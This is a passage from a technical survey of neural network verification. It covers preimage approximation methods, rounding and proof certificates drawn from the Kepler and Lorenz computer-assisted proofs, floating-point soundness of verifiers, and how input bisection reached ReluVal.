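Wherever the left side is at least 12, f is too, so the points with 7x + 23y ≥ 77 form an inner approximation of S. Its area is 6.35, larger than the 6.31 of SIVIA's inner paving at tolerance 1/8. Any point with f ≥ 12 satisfies x + 4y ≥ 12, which gives an outer approximation with area 6.5, the exact area of S. Cutting the box once, at y = 3, makes the inner approximation exact as well, because the upper part lies entirely inside S and the lower part has no unstable neurons, so its linear bounds equal f.

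Whether a user needs the inner or the outer approximation depends on the application. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) introduced INVPROP, which computes outer approximations. One test was to find the states of a simple control system that lead to a collision with an obstacle up to ten steps later. Any state outside the outer approximation is certain to avoid the collision. INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute an approximation 1.46 times as large as the true set. An older method, which also split the inputs, took 43 seconds, and its approximation was about 4,000 times as large as the true set.

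An outer approximation can't prove that any particular input satisfies the condition, so *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) computes inner approximations. *PREMAP* (2024) computes both. The algorithm repeatedly picks the region with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the true preimage, splits it on an input or an unstable neuron, and computes new linear bounds for each part. It can stop at any time with a valid result.

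Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present a faster version, PREMAP2, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. PREMAP2 chooses neurons by how loose their relaxations are and uses each split to tighten the ranges of earlier neurons and inputs, which makes that step a contractor. They tested it on traffic sign images in which an attacker can change every pixel of a patch measuring from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so between 27 and 108 color values vary. The table shows how often each method found an inner approximation covering 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. ProbSpec is Björklund and colleagues' name for Boetius and colleagues' method.

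| Method | Splits on | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | neurons | 85% | 70% |
| PREMAP | neurons | 50% | 36% |
| ProbSpec | inputs | 29% | 13% |

Most of the problems ProbSpec solved needed no splitting. Of the problems where at least one of the methods had to split, ProbSpec solved only 4% to 5%, as we would expect from input bisection with this many inputs.

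### Proven sets with estimated volumes

Polytopes have a disadvantage too, because their volumes are hard to compute. PREMAP2 estimates them from random samples, so the approximation is still proven, but the share of the input space it covers is only an estimate. Björklund and colleagues add confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide on most of their image problems with 2,000 samples.

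Their fairness experiment shows how sampling can go wrong. They estimated the probability that a network predicts a high income for women and for men, using both methods with the same input limits:

| Network and group | ProbSpec, boxes | PREMAP2, polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| Small, women | 0.564 to 0.574 | 0.584 |
| Small, men | 0.678 to 0.688 | 0.695 |
| Larger, women | 0.464 to 0.554 | 0.511 to 0.532 |
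| Larger, men | 0.633 to 0.708 | 0.669 to 0.685 |

On the small network, PREMAP2 split both neurons and found the exact preimage, so sampling is the only source of error. Its average results still fall outside the ranges that ProbSpec computed from boxes. The samples were uniform, but the population model concentrates on a small part of the input space, so most samples carried little weight.

On the larger network, PREMAP2's ranges are much narrower, and it took about 35 seconds, while ProbSpec reached the ten-minute limit. Björklund and colleagues conclude that this network violates a parity threshold of 0.15. If the threshold applies to the difference between the two groups, as it does in their discussion of the small network, the printed averages don't establish a violation. They put the difference between 0.137 and 0.174, so it could be below the threshold.

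Computing the exact volume of a preimage is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In response, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) also give up certainty about the set in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains randomized decision trees to propose regions where the condition holds, then resamples to refine them. It guarantees only with high confidence that the regions are nearly free of violations and cover most of the preimage.

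Björklund and colleagues also use their inner and outer approximations to sort inputs into certified outliers, certified non-outliers and a remainder. They present the certified non-outliers as an advance over INVPROP, which has only outer approximations. SIVIA has the same three outcomes, but they don't mention set inversion when they review earlier preimage methods from neural verification and control theory. By the citation test, they reinvented the enclosure from inside and outside, but their use of polytopes is a real addition.

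At least one recent paper on preimages, *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023), does cite the interval literature. It cites Jaulin's *A boundary approach for set inversion* along with ReluVal and INVPROP. Jaulin proves that for a continuous function, inverting the boundary of Y is enough, because the result separates the inputs inside S from those outside. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are continuous, so the theorem applies to them whenever Y has some volume.

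## Rounding and checkable records in computer-assisted proofs

A paving proves a property of a function only if every bound it relies on is valid and the boxes leave no gap. Mathematicians who have used interval branch-and-bound to prove theorems have had to convince skeptical readers of both. They round outward, cover the whole domain and keep a record of the computation that other people can check.

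Rounding matters most when a bound only just reaches the threshold. Suppose we divide every weight of the example network by ten, so that f(x, y) = relu(0.2x + 0.3y) − relu(0.1x − 0.1y) on [4, 6] × [1, 5], and the property becomes f ≥ 0.7. After the cut at x = 5, the natural lower bound on the left half is exactly 0.7. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds this to 0.7000000000000001, so the program would accept the box using a bound that is slightly too high. With outward rounding, the bound is just under 0.7, and the program has to cut the box again. The error is harmless here because the true minimum is 0.8, but in another case it could hide a violation.

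### The inequalities behind the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998. As Hales (2024) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, twelve referees worked on it for years until they quit from exhaustion. The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

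In 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a proof assistant could check it. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a statement as a theorem only after deriving it from axioms by fixed rules. In HOL Light, which Flyspeck used for most of the proof, the code that applies these rules is only a few hundred lines long.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture depends on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities. They usually state that, at every point of a box in at most six variables, at least one of the functions f₁, …, fₖ is negative (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*). The functions contain square roots, arctangents and similar operations.

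Natural extensions would require an enormous number of boxes, so the program uses a second-order Taylor bound. It evaluates the function and its gradient near the midpoint and bounds the second derivatives over the whole box. The true range of x − arctan x on [1, 2] is about [0.215, 0.893]. The Taylor bound gives [0.108, 0.927], while the natural extension gives [−0.11, 1.22].

A few of the inequalities state that f ≤ 0 on a box where f equals 0 at one corner, so bisection alone would never finish there. The proof computes f at that corner in exact arithmetic, then uses the signs of the partial derivatives to show that f is no larger anywhere nearby. Subdivision proves the inequality on the rest of the box.

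### From a tree of boxes to a theorem

Solovyev and Hales (2013), in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, separate the search for a proof from the check. An ordinary program, which nobody has to trust, looks for a subdivision that works. Its output is a tree called a solution certificate, with these main types of node:

- **Pass:** the bound on this box proves the inequality.
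- **Split:** halve the box along variable j and continue with both halves.
- **Monotone:** the function is monotone in variable j, so continue with the face where it is largest.
- **Convex:** the function is convex in variable j, so continue with the two opposite faces.

The tree contains no coordinates, because the checker can work out every box from the starting box and the splits.

HOL Light then turns the tree into a proof, starting at the leaves. For each leaf, it derives a theorem that f < 0 on that box. At each split, it combines the theorems for the two halves into a theorem that f < 0 on the whole box. The theorem at the root covers the entire domain, so a missing box would prevent HOL Light from proving it. A mistake in the search can waste time but can't produce a false theorem.

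Monotone boxes require more care in the formal proof. Like Hansen's test, the search program discards a monotone box if the relevant face lies inside the domain. A neighboring box also contains that face, so the formal proof must first establish the inequality on the neighbor, and two neighbors could each depend on the other. This happens with −x² − 1 < 0 on [−1, 1] when the interval is split at 0. The function rises on the left half and falls on the right, so monotonicity reduces the inequality on each half to the inequality at 0, which neither half proves.

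Solovyev and Hales break such ties by counting a function as decreasing only if its derivative is strictly negative. In the example, the right half no longer qualifies, because the derivative is zero at its left end. They also rewrite the tree as a list of smaller trees, each referring only to earlier ones.

The check is slow because HOL Light doesn't use the processor's floating-point unit. Every sum and product is itself a theorem. On the inequalities that Solovyev and Hales tested, the formal check took 2,000 to 4,000 times as long as the original C++ program, which needs about ten hours for the full set. To save time, the search program also records the lowest precision that is sufficient at each node, and whether the natural extension is enough. They still expected the full set to take more than four years on one computer. (Multiplying ten hours by their average factor of 3,000 gives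 about three and a half.)

The actual run in 2014 was faster. According to Hales and colleagues, it took about 5,000 processor-hours on a cloud service, roughly 500 times as long as the C++ program took, although the machines were different. A second run at Radboud University took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

For these runs, the team had divided the domains into more than 23,000 pieces and checked them in separate sessions. HOL Light cannot pass a theorem from one session to another, so the team built a modified version that imports a theorem only if its digital fingerprint matches. The fingerprint covers the theorem's statement and every definition and axiom behind it. The team then combined the results for the pieces into a single theorem, which confirmed that no piece was missing.

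Flyspeck took an estimated 20 work-years and corrected hundreds of small errors in the text, as well as a bug in another of the programs. Because the team rewrote much of the argument, Flyspeck certifies the new proof and not the one from 1998.

### Tucker's proof for the Lorenz attractor

In 1963 Edward Lorenz published three differential equations as a crude model of the atmosphere. In simulations, almost every solution approached the same intricate set, now called the Lorenz attractor, and tiny differences between starting points grew rapidly. For decades no one could prove that the equations really behave this way, and Steven Smale included the question in a list of problems for the twenty-first century. Tucker (2002) answered it in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*.

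Tucker's program builds up the domain it covers as it runs. It follows solutions from the plane x₃ = 27 until they come back to it, and looks for a region N of the plane such that every solution that starts in N and returns to the plane lands in N again. The search begins with one square of width 1/128. The program computes rectangles that are certain to contain every point where solutions from that square return, adds all the grid squares that these rectangles touch, and repeats the process for the new squares. The search is complete when there are no new squares to add, which happened at 7,260 squares. The symmetry of the equations supplies a mirror image of each.

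Between returns, the program moves each rectangle in short steps from one plane to the next, using interval bounds on the direction and time of travel. It bisects any rectangle that grows wider than a set limit. Tucker considers this bisection, which reduces the wrapping effect, probably the most fundamental idea in the program. An interval arithmetic library handles the outward rounding.

To prove sensitivity to the starting point, the program attaches a cone of directions to each square. It shows that the return map sends every cone into the cones at its destination, and it bounds how much vectors in each cone grow. Tucker was surprised to find regions where a single return shrinks vectors in every direction, but growth elsewhere makes up for this. After an initial stretch, every orbit divides into stretches of at most 31 returns, and the vectors grow by a factor of more than 2.79 over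 each stretch.

Interval steps can't follow solutions that pass very close to the origin. The flow stops at the origin, so a solution near it can take arbitrarily long to get past. Tucker interrupts the computation at a small cube around the origin and uses mathematical analysis to bound where solutions leave the cube. The whole computation took about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

Tucker published the source code and the output of the run on a web page, *A Rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, along with a short program that follows many sample points using standard numerical methods. This program could reveal a gross error, but it proves nothing about the points between the samples.

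Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his code, as Immler (2018) reports in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*. Immler wrote a new solver, proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and used it to certify the numerical part of the proof. The certification took 132 processor-hours, compared with 30 for Tucker's program on a different machine.

The slowdown is a factor of a little over 4, compared with thousands for the Kepler inequalities. Immler proved the algorithm correct once, then translated it into ordinary code and ran that, whereas HOL Light proves each arithmetic result separately. Immler's method is much faster, but readers must also trust the translation and the compiler.

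Improving the algorithm saved even more time. An earlier version of Immler's solver took about 7,000 hours to enclose the attractor without the cones, and the new one takes about 3. Most of the speedup came from bisecting less often and using fewer intermediate planes.

The formal proof is still incomplete. Immler assumes Tucker's bounds near the origin, which take more than 24 pages to derive, and leaves the final step from the numerical results to the attractor's existence for future work.

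### Rounding in neural verifiers

ReluVal follows the interval tradition by rounding every bound outward in 32-bit arithmetic. Wang and colleagues report that some counterexamples from an earlier verifier, Reluplex, were false because of rounding. Users can easily detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is more dangerous because it gives them nothing to test.

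Many fast verifiers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that no complete verifier of this kind then offered any guarantee. In 2021 Zombori, Bánhelyi, Csendes and colleagues showed that numerical errors in an optimization solver can lead a verifier to certify a false property. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ran their test on eight verifier setups, and three gave a false certificate.

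Outward rounding prevents such errors in the verifier but not in the deployed network, whose result can depend on the order of additions. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds five copies of 0.4 to 100, one at a time. The exact sum is 102, but the machine rounds 100.4 back to 100 every time and ends with 100. If a verifier adds the small numbers first, it gets exactly 2, then 102, so its interval [102, 102] contains the exact sum but not the machine's answer. If it instead adds in the machine's order and rounds outward at each step, it gets [100, 105], which contains both.

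Szász and colleagues prove in general that interval bounds cover the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as that network, but otherwise may not. Parallel hardware can change the order from run to run. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, since the deployed network still rounds.

They then tested ten setups of eight verifiers on four networks designed to exploit the mismatch. On two of the networks, all ten setups certified properties that the deployed network can violate. For one of these, the violation didn't occur in any of the eight environments they tried, although other orders of addition would produce it. The experiment shows that someone could deliberately hide such violations in a network, but not that rounding causes errors of this size in networks that nobody has tampered with.

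### Is a safety margin enough?

One could argue that a proof in real numbers is good enough if it leaves a margin, because rounding errors are tiny. To guarantee f ≥ c in deployment, the verifier would prove f ≥ c + m, with m larger than any possible rounding error.

This works well for the original example network, f(x, y) = relu(2x + 3y) − relu(x − y). In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The results that need rounding are 3y, 2x + 3y, x − y and the output, which are at most 15, 27, 5 and 27 in absolute value. The total error is therefore at most about 74 · 2⁻²⁴, or 0.0000044. The true minimum exceeds the threshold of 7 by 1, more than 200,000 times this error bound.

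The worst case grows quickly with depth. Consider a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, like the collision-avoidance networks, and inputs of at most 1 in absolute value. Suppose that the absolute values of the weights into each neuron, including its constant term, add up to at most s, where s is at least 1. Each of the seven layers rounds a term at most 51 times, so the standard error bound for sums gives a total of about

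7 · 51 · 2⁻²⁴ · s⁷.

This is 0.003 for s = 2 but 1.7 for s = 5. Actual errors are usually much smaller because roundings partly cancel. But the formula holds for every order of addition, so a margin computed this way is also valid on parallel hardware, provided that each operation has single-precision accuracy and no number overflows or underflows.

A safety margin accounts for rounding error soundly if it is computed from the network's weights. A small margin fixed in advance is unsafe if the network comes from an untrusted source, since Szász and colleagues show that rounding can change a network's behavior arbitrarily. A margin also doesn't help when the property barely holds, as in the last few proofs when searching for the largest region on which a classifier gives the same answer.

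Another option is to change how the network computes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* suggests quantizing the network (restricting its numbers to a coarse grid) so that the verifier can model the deployed arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic for the same reason. Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, as long as nothing overflows.

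### Certificates from neural verifiers

Even with correct rounding, a verifier can have bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible because the software is too complex. The alternative, which Solovyev and Hales chose, is to let an unverified program do the search and have a small program check its record.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a system for Marabou, a verifier that splits on neurons. The record is a tree of cases, and each leaf stores multipliers that combine linear inequalities into a contradiction. We can write such a proof of f ≥ 7 for the example network by hand, with one split on the unstable neuron x − y:

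- If the neuron is active, f is x + 4y. Adding x ≥ 4 and 4 times y ≥ 1 gives f ≥ 8, which contradicts f < 7. The multipliers are 1 and 4.
- If it is inactive, f is 2x + 3y. The multipliers 2 and 3 give f ≥ 11, which is also a contradiction.

The checker only has to walk through the tree and add up inequalities. If a leaf fails the check, the user gets a warning, and another solver can supply a new proof for that leaf.

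The original checker was a C++ program that itself used floating-point numbers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) replaced it with a slower version that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic and is written in a language that allows the checker to be formally verified. That proof was unfinished, but in 2025 *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reported the first certified checker for neural network verification. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a certificate format that isn't tied to one solver and stores multipliers as fractions.

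These proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but didn't need. The best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%, but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. A counterexample is a short disproof of a false property, but true properties probably don't all have short proofs. If they did, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

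### The size of a certificate for a bisection tree

Input bisection allows a much smaller record. In Solovyev and Hales's format, the proof of f ≥ 7 with the natural extension is "split x, pass, pass". A tree with B leaves has B − 1 splits and 2B − 1 nodes in all. If every cut is at the midpoint, the record needs one bit per node to distinguish splits from leaves and three bits per split to identify one of five inputs, for a total of 5B − 4 bits.

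Without clipping, alpha-beta-CROWN's run on the collision-avoidance benchmark had 7.15 million subproblems. Even if all of them were leaves, the record would take up only about 4.5 megabytes. If each leaf instead stored an eight-byte multiplier for each of the network's 300 hidden neurons, the record would take up about 17 gigabytes.

With the small record, the checker has more work to do because it must bound the network again on every leaf. It can skip the boxes that the verifier split, so it computes about half as many bounds as the search did, and it doesn't have to choose which inputs to split or look for counterexamples. The record could also include the slopes λ that a verifier tuned for its linear relaxations. Any λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the checker could use these values without trusting the program that found them, but storing them would make the record much larger.

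The earlier proofs give a rough idea of the checking time. Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal proved one difficult property within four hours on an eight-core machine. Repeating half of that work would take about two hours in ordinary code, nine hours with Immler's slowdown and 250 days with a 3,000-fold slowdown. The estimates could be far off because these slowdowns come from very different functions. They still suggest that a verified checker running compiled code would be practical for networks of this size, but that proving every operation inside HOL Light would not.

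No neural verifier appears to export its bisection tree as a certificate, so by the report's classification this technique is unused.

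## How input bisection reached neural network verifiers

A verifier that bisects its inputs works much like an interval branch-and-bound program, but this similarity alone doesn't prove that verification researchers got input bisection from interval analysis. The claim also requires that the researchers knew the older work and that no other source explains the similarity as well. The evidence on all three points is much stronger for ReluVal than for Bunel and colleagues' branch-and-bound framework, which appeared at about the same time.

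### Matching details

Sharing the basic loop is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone whose bound on a box is too loose may think of trying a smaller box. A shared detail is stronger evidence if the inventor could easily have chosen something else.

Wang and colleagues use the smear score to choose which input interval to bisect, as in earlier work on interval branch-and-bound, although many other scores would have worked. Their convergence proof also follows Moore's.

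Bunel and colleagues' framework has less in common with interval analysis. It follows the general steps of branch-and-bound, which are the same in every field, and many of its bounds come from linear programs.

### What the researchers cited

Wang and colleagues clearly knew the field of interval analysis. In the April 2018 version of their ReluVal paper, 10 of the 44 references are to interval analysis or its applications. For smear, they cite Kearfott's book *Rigorous Global Search* and Kearfott and Novoa's paper on INTBIS, a program that bisects boxes. They also cite Moore's 1962 Stanford report, Jaulin and Walter's work on parameter estimation, and a 1994 paper by Vaidyanathan and El-Halwagi on global optimization with intervals.

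However, they cite no interval source for bisecting a box after an inconclusive bound. They call this step "iterative interval refinement" because they see it as similar in spirit to abstraction refinement, a program analysis technique for which they cite two papers.

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel and colleagues trace the ingredients of earlier verifiers to the optimization, formal verification and machine learning communities. For branch-and-bound, they cite Land and Doig's work on integer programming and a 2016 survey. They don't mention interval analysis as a separate source, and they use interval arithmetic only as one way to bound neurons.

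### Could the idea have come from elsewhere?

A program analyzer that uses abstraction refinement first checks a simplified model of a program. If it finds an error in the model that the real program doesn't have, it makes the model more detailed and tries again. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied this idea to neural networks in 2010. *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016) explains their method. They build an abstract version of the network such that if the abstract network is safe, the original is too, and check it with an existing solver, HySAT. If HySAT finds a false counterexample, they refine the abstraction by an amount that depends on a parameter set in advance. They tested the method on a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot's hand from six joint angles.

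Pulina and Tacchella's abstraction refinement resembles ReluVal's method in that both start with a coarse answer and refine it after a failure. But Pulina and Tacchella refine the description of the network, while ReluVal keeps the same description and shrinks the box of inputs. Abstraction refinement also doesn't explain the smear rule or the proof that the error falls like 1/N.

The premises therefore hold for most of ReluVal. It took its arithmetic, convergence proof and rule for choosing which side to bisect from interval analysis, and its version of the loop counts as inherited under the citation test. The initial decision to bisect could have come from either interval analysis or operations research. Operations research explains the whole loop used by Bunel and colleagues, and they cite work from that field.

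The second lineage seems to matter more today. When *Closing the Loop* describes how current verifiers combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound, it credits Bunel and colleagues' 2020 paper and a later paper by Xu and colleagues, not ReluVal.

### Earlier proofs by subdivision

Wang and colleagues describe ReluVal as, to their knowledge, the first system to use interval arithmetic for formal guarantees of "DNN (deep neural network) security". The strongest evidence against a broad reading of this claim is Tateishi and Tamura's patent for the Japanese car-parts maker Denso, *Verification method of neural network and verification apparatus thereof*. It describes a program that proves a network stays within a tolerance ε of the function it was trained to imitate. The original Japanese application dates from December 1997, more than twenty years before ReluVal.

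The program takes a box of inputs from a stack and computes an interval N for the network's output and an interval T for the correct output. The difference E = N − T contains every error the network can make on that box. As in SIVIA, the box passes if E lies within [−ε, ε] and fails if E lies entirely outside it. Otherwise, the program divides the box and puts the pieces back on the stack.

In a second version, the program stops dividing a box once E is narrower than a set fraction of ε, and labels the box a "critical point". Tateishi and Tamura cite *Rigorous Global Search* for interval arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues later cited the same book for smear. The patent's references don't include Jaulin and Walter.

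Subtracting T from N brings back the dependency problem, because both depend on the same inputs. Suppose both functions equal x on [0, 1]. The error is 0 everywhere, but E is [−1, 1]. With a tolerance of 0.1, repeated halving has to produce 16 pieces before every piece passes.

A third version bounds each neuron's input with both the natural extension and a centered form based on slopes, then takes the intersection of the two intervals. In Tateishi and Tamura's example, two identical hidden neurons feed the output neuron with weights 1 and −1, so the output neuron's input is always 0. The natural extension bounds it by [−0.381, 0.381] and the centered form by [−0.081, 0.081].

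They tested the program on two networks that set the blower speed in a car's air conditioner from three temperatures and the strength of the sunlight. The larger network has hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons. They estimated that testing all 558 billion combinations of input values would take 498 days. The interval program started with a single box and finished in 6.5 minutes.

Before Wang and colleagues, Tateishi and Tamura had already combined interval arithmetic with repeated subdivision to prove a property of a trained network with more than one hidden layer. One could still defend Wang and colleagues' claim by reading "DNN security" narrowly, since Tateishi and Tamura's networks were small and their application was an air conditioner, not a security system.

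Other histories of the field also start too late. Bunel and colleagues name Radoslaw Zakrzewski's 2001 paper as the first to verify simple networks, while *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) starts with Pulina and Tacchella.

Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, worked on networks that replace large look-up tables in aircraft software. The method evaluates the network on a uniform grid and uses the largest possible growth rate to bound the error between grid points. In one dimension, if the function has values f₀ and f₁ at the ends of an interval of width h and its slope never exceeds K in absolute value, it can't rise above

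(f₀ + f₁ + K·h) / 2

anywhere in between. If the bounds are too loose, the user makes the grid finer for some or all inputs and repeats the procedure, according to Zakrzewski's patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*. This is close to Moore's uniform subdivision, but with growth rates in place of interval arithmetic. It shows that people could arrive at subdivision without using interval methods.

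De Weerdt and colleagues came closer to current verifiers in 2009, when they used interval branch-and-bound to find a network's largest output, which includes proving an upper limit on that output. They also enclosed each tanh neuron between two linear functions of its input, which gave linear bounds on the whole network in terms of its inputs. They worked with only one hidden layer, and verifiers such as CROWN later used bounds of the same form in deep networks. De Weerdt and colleagues knew the interval literature and explained how their bounds differed from Hansen's generalized intervals.

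They tested the method on random networks with one, two and three inputs. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, but much more steeply with the number of inputs. In 2015, Adam, Karras and colleagues also applied SIVIA to trained networks. This earlier neural work weakens Wang and colleagues' claim to be first, but they cite none of it, so it doesn't explain where ReluVal came from.

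### ReluVal on the collision-avoidance networks

ReluVal stood out for its performance in verifying the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which other verifiers had struggled with. ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs and computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

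Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, which splits on neurons. According to *A Unified View*, Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every neuron and repairs violated constraints one at a time, using the simplex method for the linear ones. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits that neuron into its two cases.

The comparison covered ten properties from the Reluplex paper and five new ones. The table shows six of them and the total for all 15:

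| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder; "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | over 443,560 s | 14,603 s | over 30 |
| 2: same inputs; "clear" doesn't have the highest score | 34 | 123,420 s | 117,243 s | 1.05 |
| 3: intruder approaching head-on; don't advise "clear" | 42 | 35,040 s | 19,019 s | 1.8 |
| 6: distant intruder; advise "clear" | 1 | 220,331 s | 47 s | 4,729 |
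| 9: nearby intruder; advise strong left | 1 | 116,442 s | 15,640 s | 7.4 |
| 12: same inputs as 1; advise "clear" | 1 | 2,556 s | 0.1 s | 24,580 |
| All 15 | | over 1,513,000 s | 177,844 s | over 8.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but they don't explain how they calculated this. The mean of the speedups on the 15 properties is about 2,300, and most of that comes from property 12, which took ReluVal a tenth of a second. The geometric mean is about 120 and the median is 107. In total time over all 15 properties, ReluVal was at least 8.5 times faster. The true factor is larger, because Reluplex timed out on some of the networks for four properties. Property 2 took two thirds of ReluVal's total time.

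ReluVal may also have benefited from the hardware. Wang and colleagues ran both programs on the same multi-core machine, and they describe solvers like Reluplex as hard to parallelize, whereas ReluVal can process many sub-boxes at once. If the table gives elapsed times and Reluplex used one core, ReluVal may have done more computation than Reluplex on property 2.

Bisection also needed load balancing to run efficiently in parallel, because the search trees were so uneven that most processor threads sat idle while a few worked through the hardest boxes. ReluVal therefore tracks the last ten depths each thread has reached, uses them to estimate how much work remains, and gives part of the slowest thread's work to new threads.

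The tests also showed that a systematic search can find violations that a gradient-based attack misses. ReluVal found counterexamples in 40 cases. A leading attack by Carlini and Wagner found them in 24 of those cases starting from 50 inputs, and in 6 starting from 10.

### Why verifiers split on neurons when there are many inputs

ReluVal did much less well on images. Wang and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by at most 1, 721 when the limit was 2, and almost none when it was 5. Some of the remaining images may have had real counterexamples, but ReluVal also ran out of time on some.

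A toy network from Bunel and colleagues' paper shows why many inputs are a problem. With both inputs in [−2, 2], it computes

y = −relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(−x₁ − x₂),

which equals −|x₁ + x₂|. The property is y > −5, and the true minimum is −4. The natural extension gives a lower bound of −8.

Splitting on the first neuron proves the property in two cases. If x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, the second relu is 0 and y is −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. The other case is symmetric. Input bisection with the natural extension has to halve both input intervals, which makes four boxes.

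If the network adds up n inputs instead of two, and the property is y > −2.5n, splitting on the neuron still takes two cases. With input bisection, while the neurons are unstable, the natural lower bound is minus the total width of the box's sides. This bound starts at −4n and each cut raises it by at most 2, so every branch needs more than 3n/4 cuts. The neurons can't become stable any sooner. For 784 inputs, every branch needs at least 589 cuts, which produces at least 2⁵⁸⁹ boxes. A linear relaxation proves this property without any splitting, so the example shows only how quickly the two kinds of search tree can grow.

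Splitting on neurons can also take exponential time, because k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons but only five inputs, so bisecting its inputs is often better. For networks with many inputs, Bunel and colleagues found that rules for splitting inputs were either slow to compute or ineffective on convolutional networks, the usual type for images. They therefore designed a new rule for choosing which neuron to split.

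### Where verifiers bisect inputs now

Input bisection is still used for networks with few inputs, including those of ACAS Xu. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 tests, alpha-beta-CROWN without clipping took less than five minutes on the ACAS Xu benchmark. ReluVal took about two days to check its 15 properties, although the hardware and the sets of problems were different. Researchers are still changing the method. In 2026, Hjort and Rezine used cuts that aren't parallel to the sides of the input box.

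Control systems give verifiers another reason to split ranges. *Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, introduces CLIPPER, a verifier for systems in which a neural network controls a machine over many time steps. If x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, the next state is

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e)·δ.

Here F describes how the machine moves by itself, u is the network, B is a matrix that converts the network's output into an effect on the machine, e is a disturbance and δ is the length of a time step.

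F is often a smooth nonlinear function, so unlike a ReLU it doesn't divide into two linear cases. A verifier can enclose F between linear functions, but it has to narrow the range of states to tighten that enclosure. CLIPPER therefore both splits neurons in the controller and cuts the ranges of state variables to improve its bounds on F.

ReluVal bisects only the initial inputs, but CLIPPER can also cut the range of a state at a later step. For example, it could treat trajectories with a high speed at the third step separately from those with a low speed. *Closing the Loop* proves that if the slopes of the linear bounds stay the same, the enclosures of the two halves together never extend beyond the enclosure of the whole. Under that condition, a cut cannot make the enclosure of F worse, as with an isotonic inclusion function.
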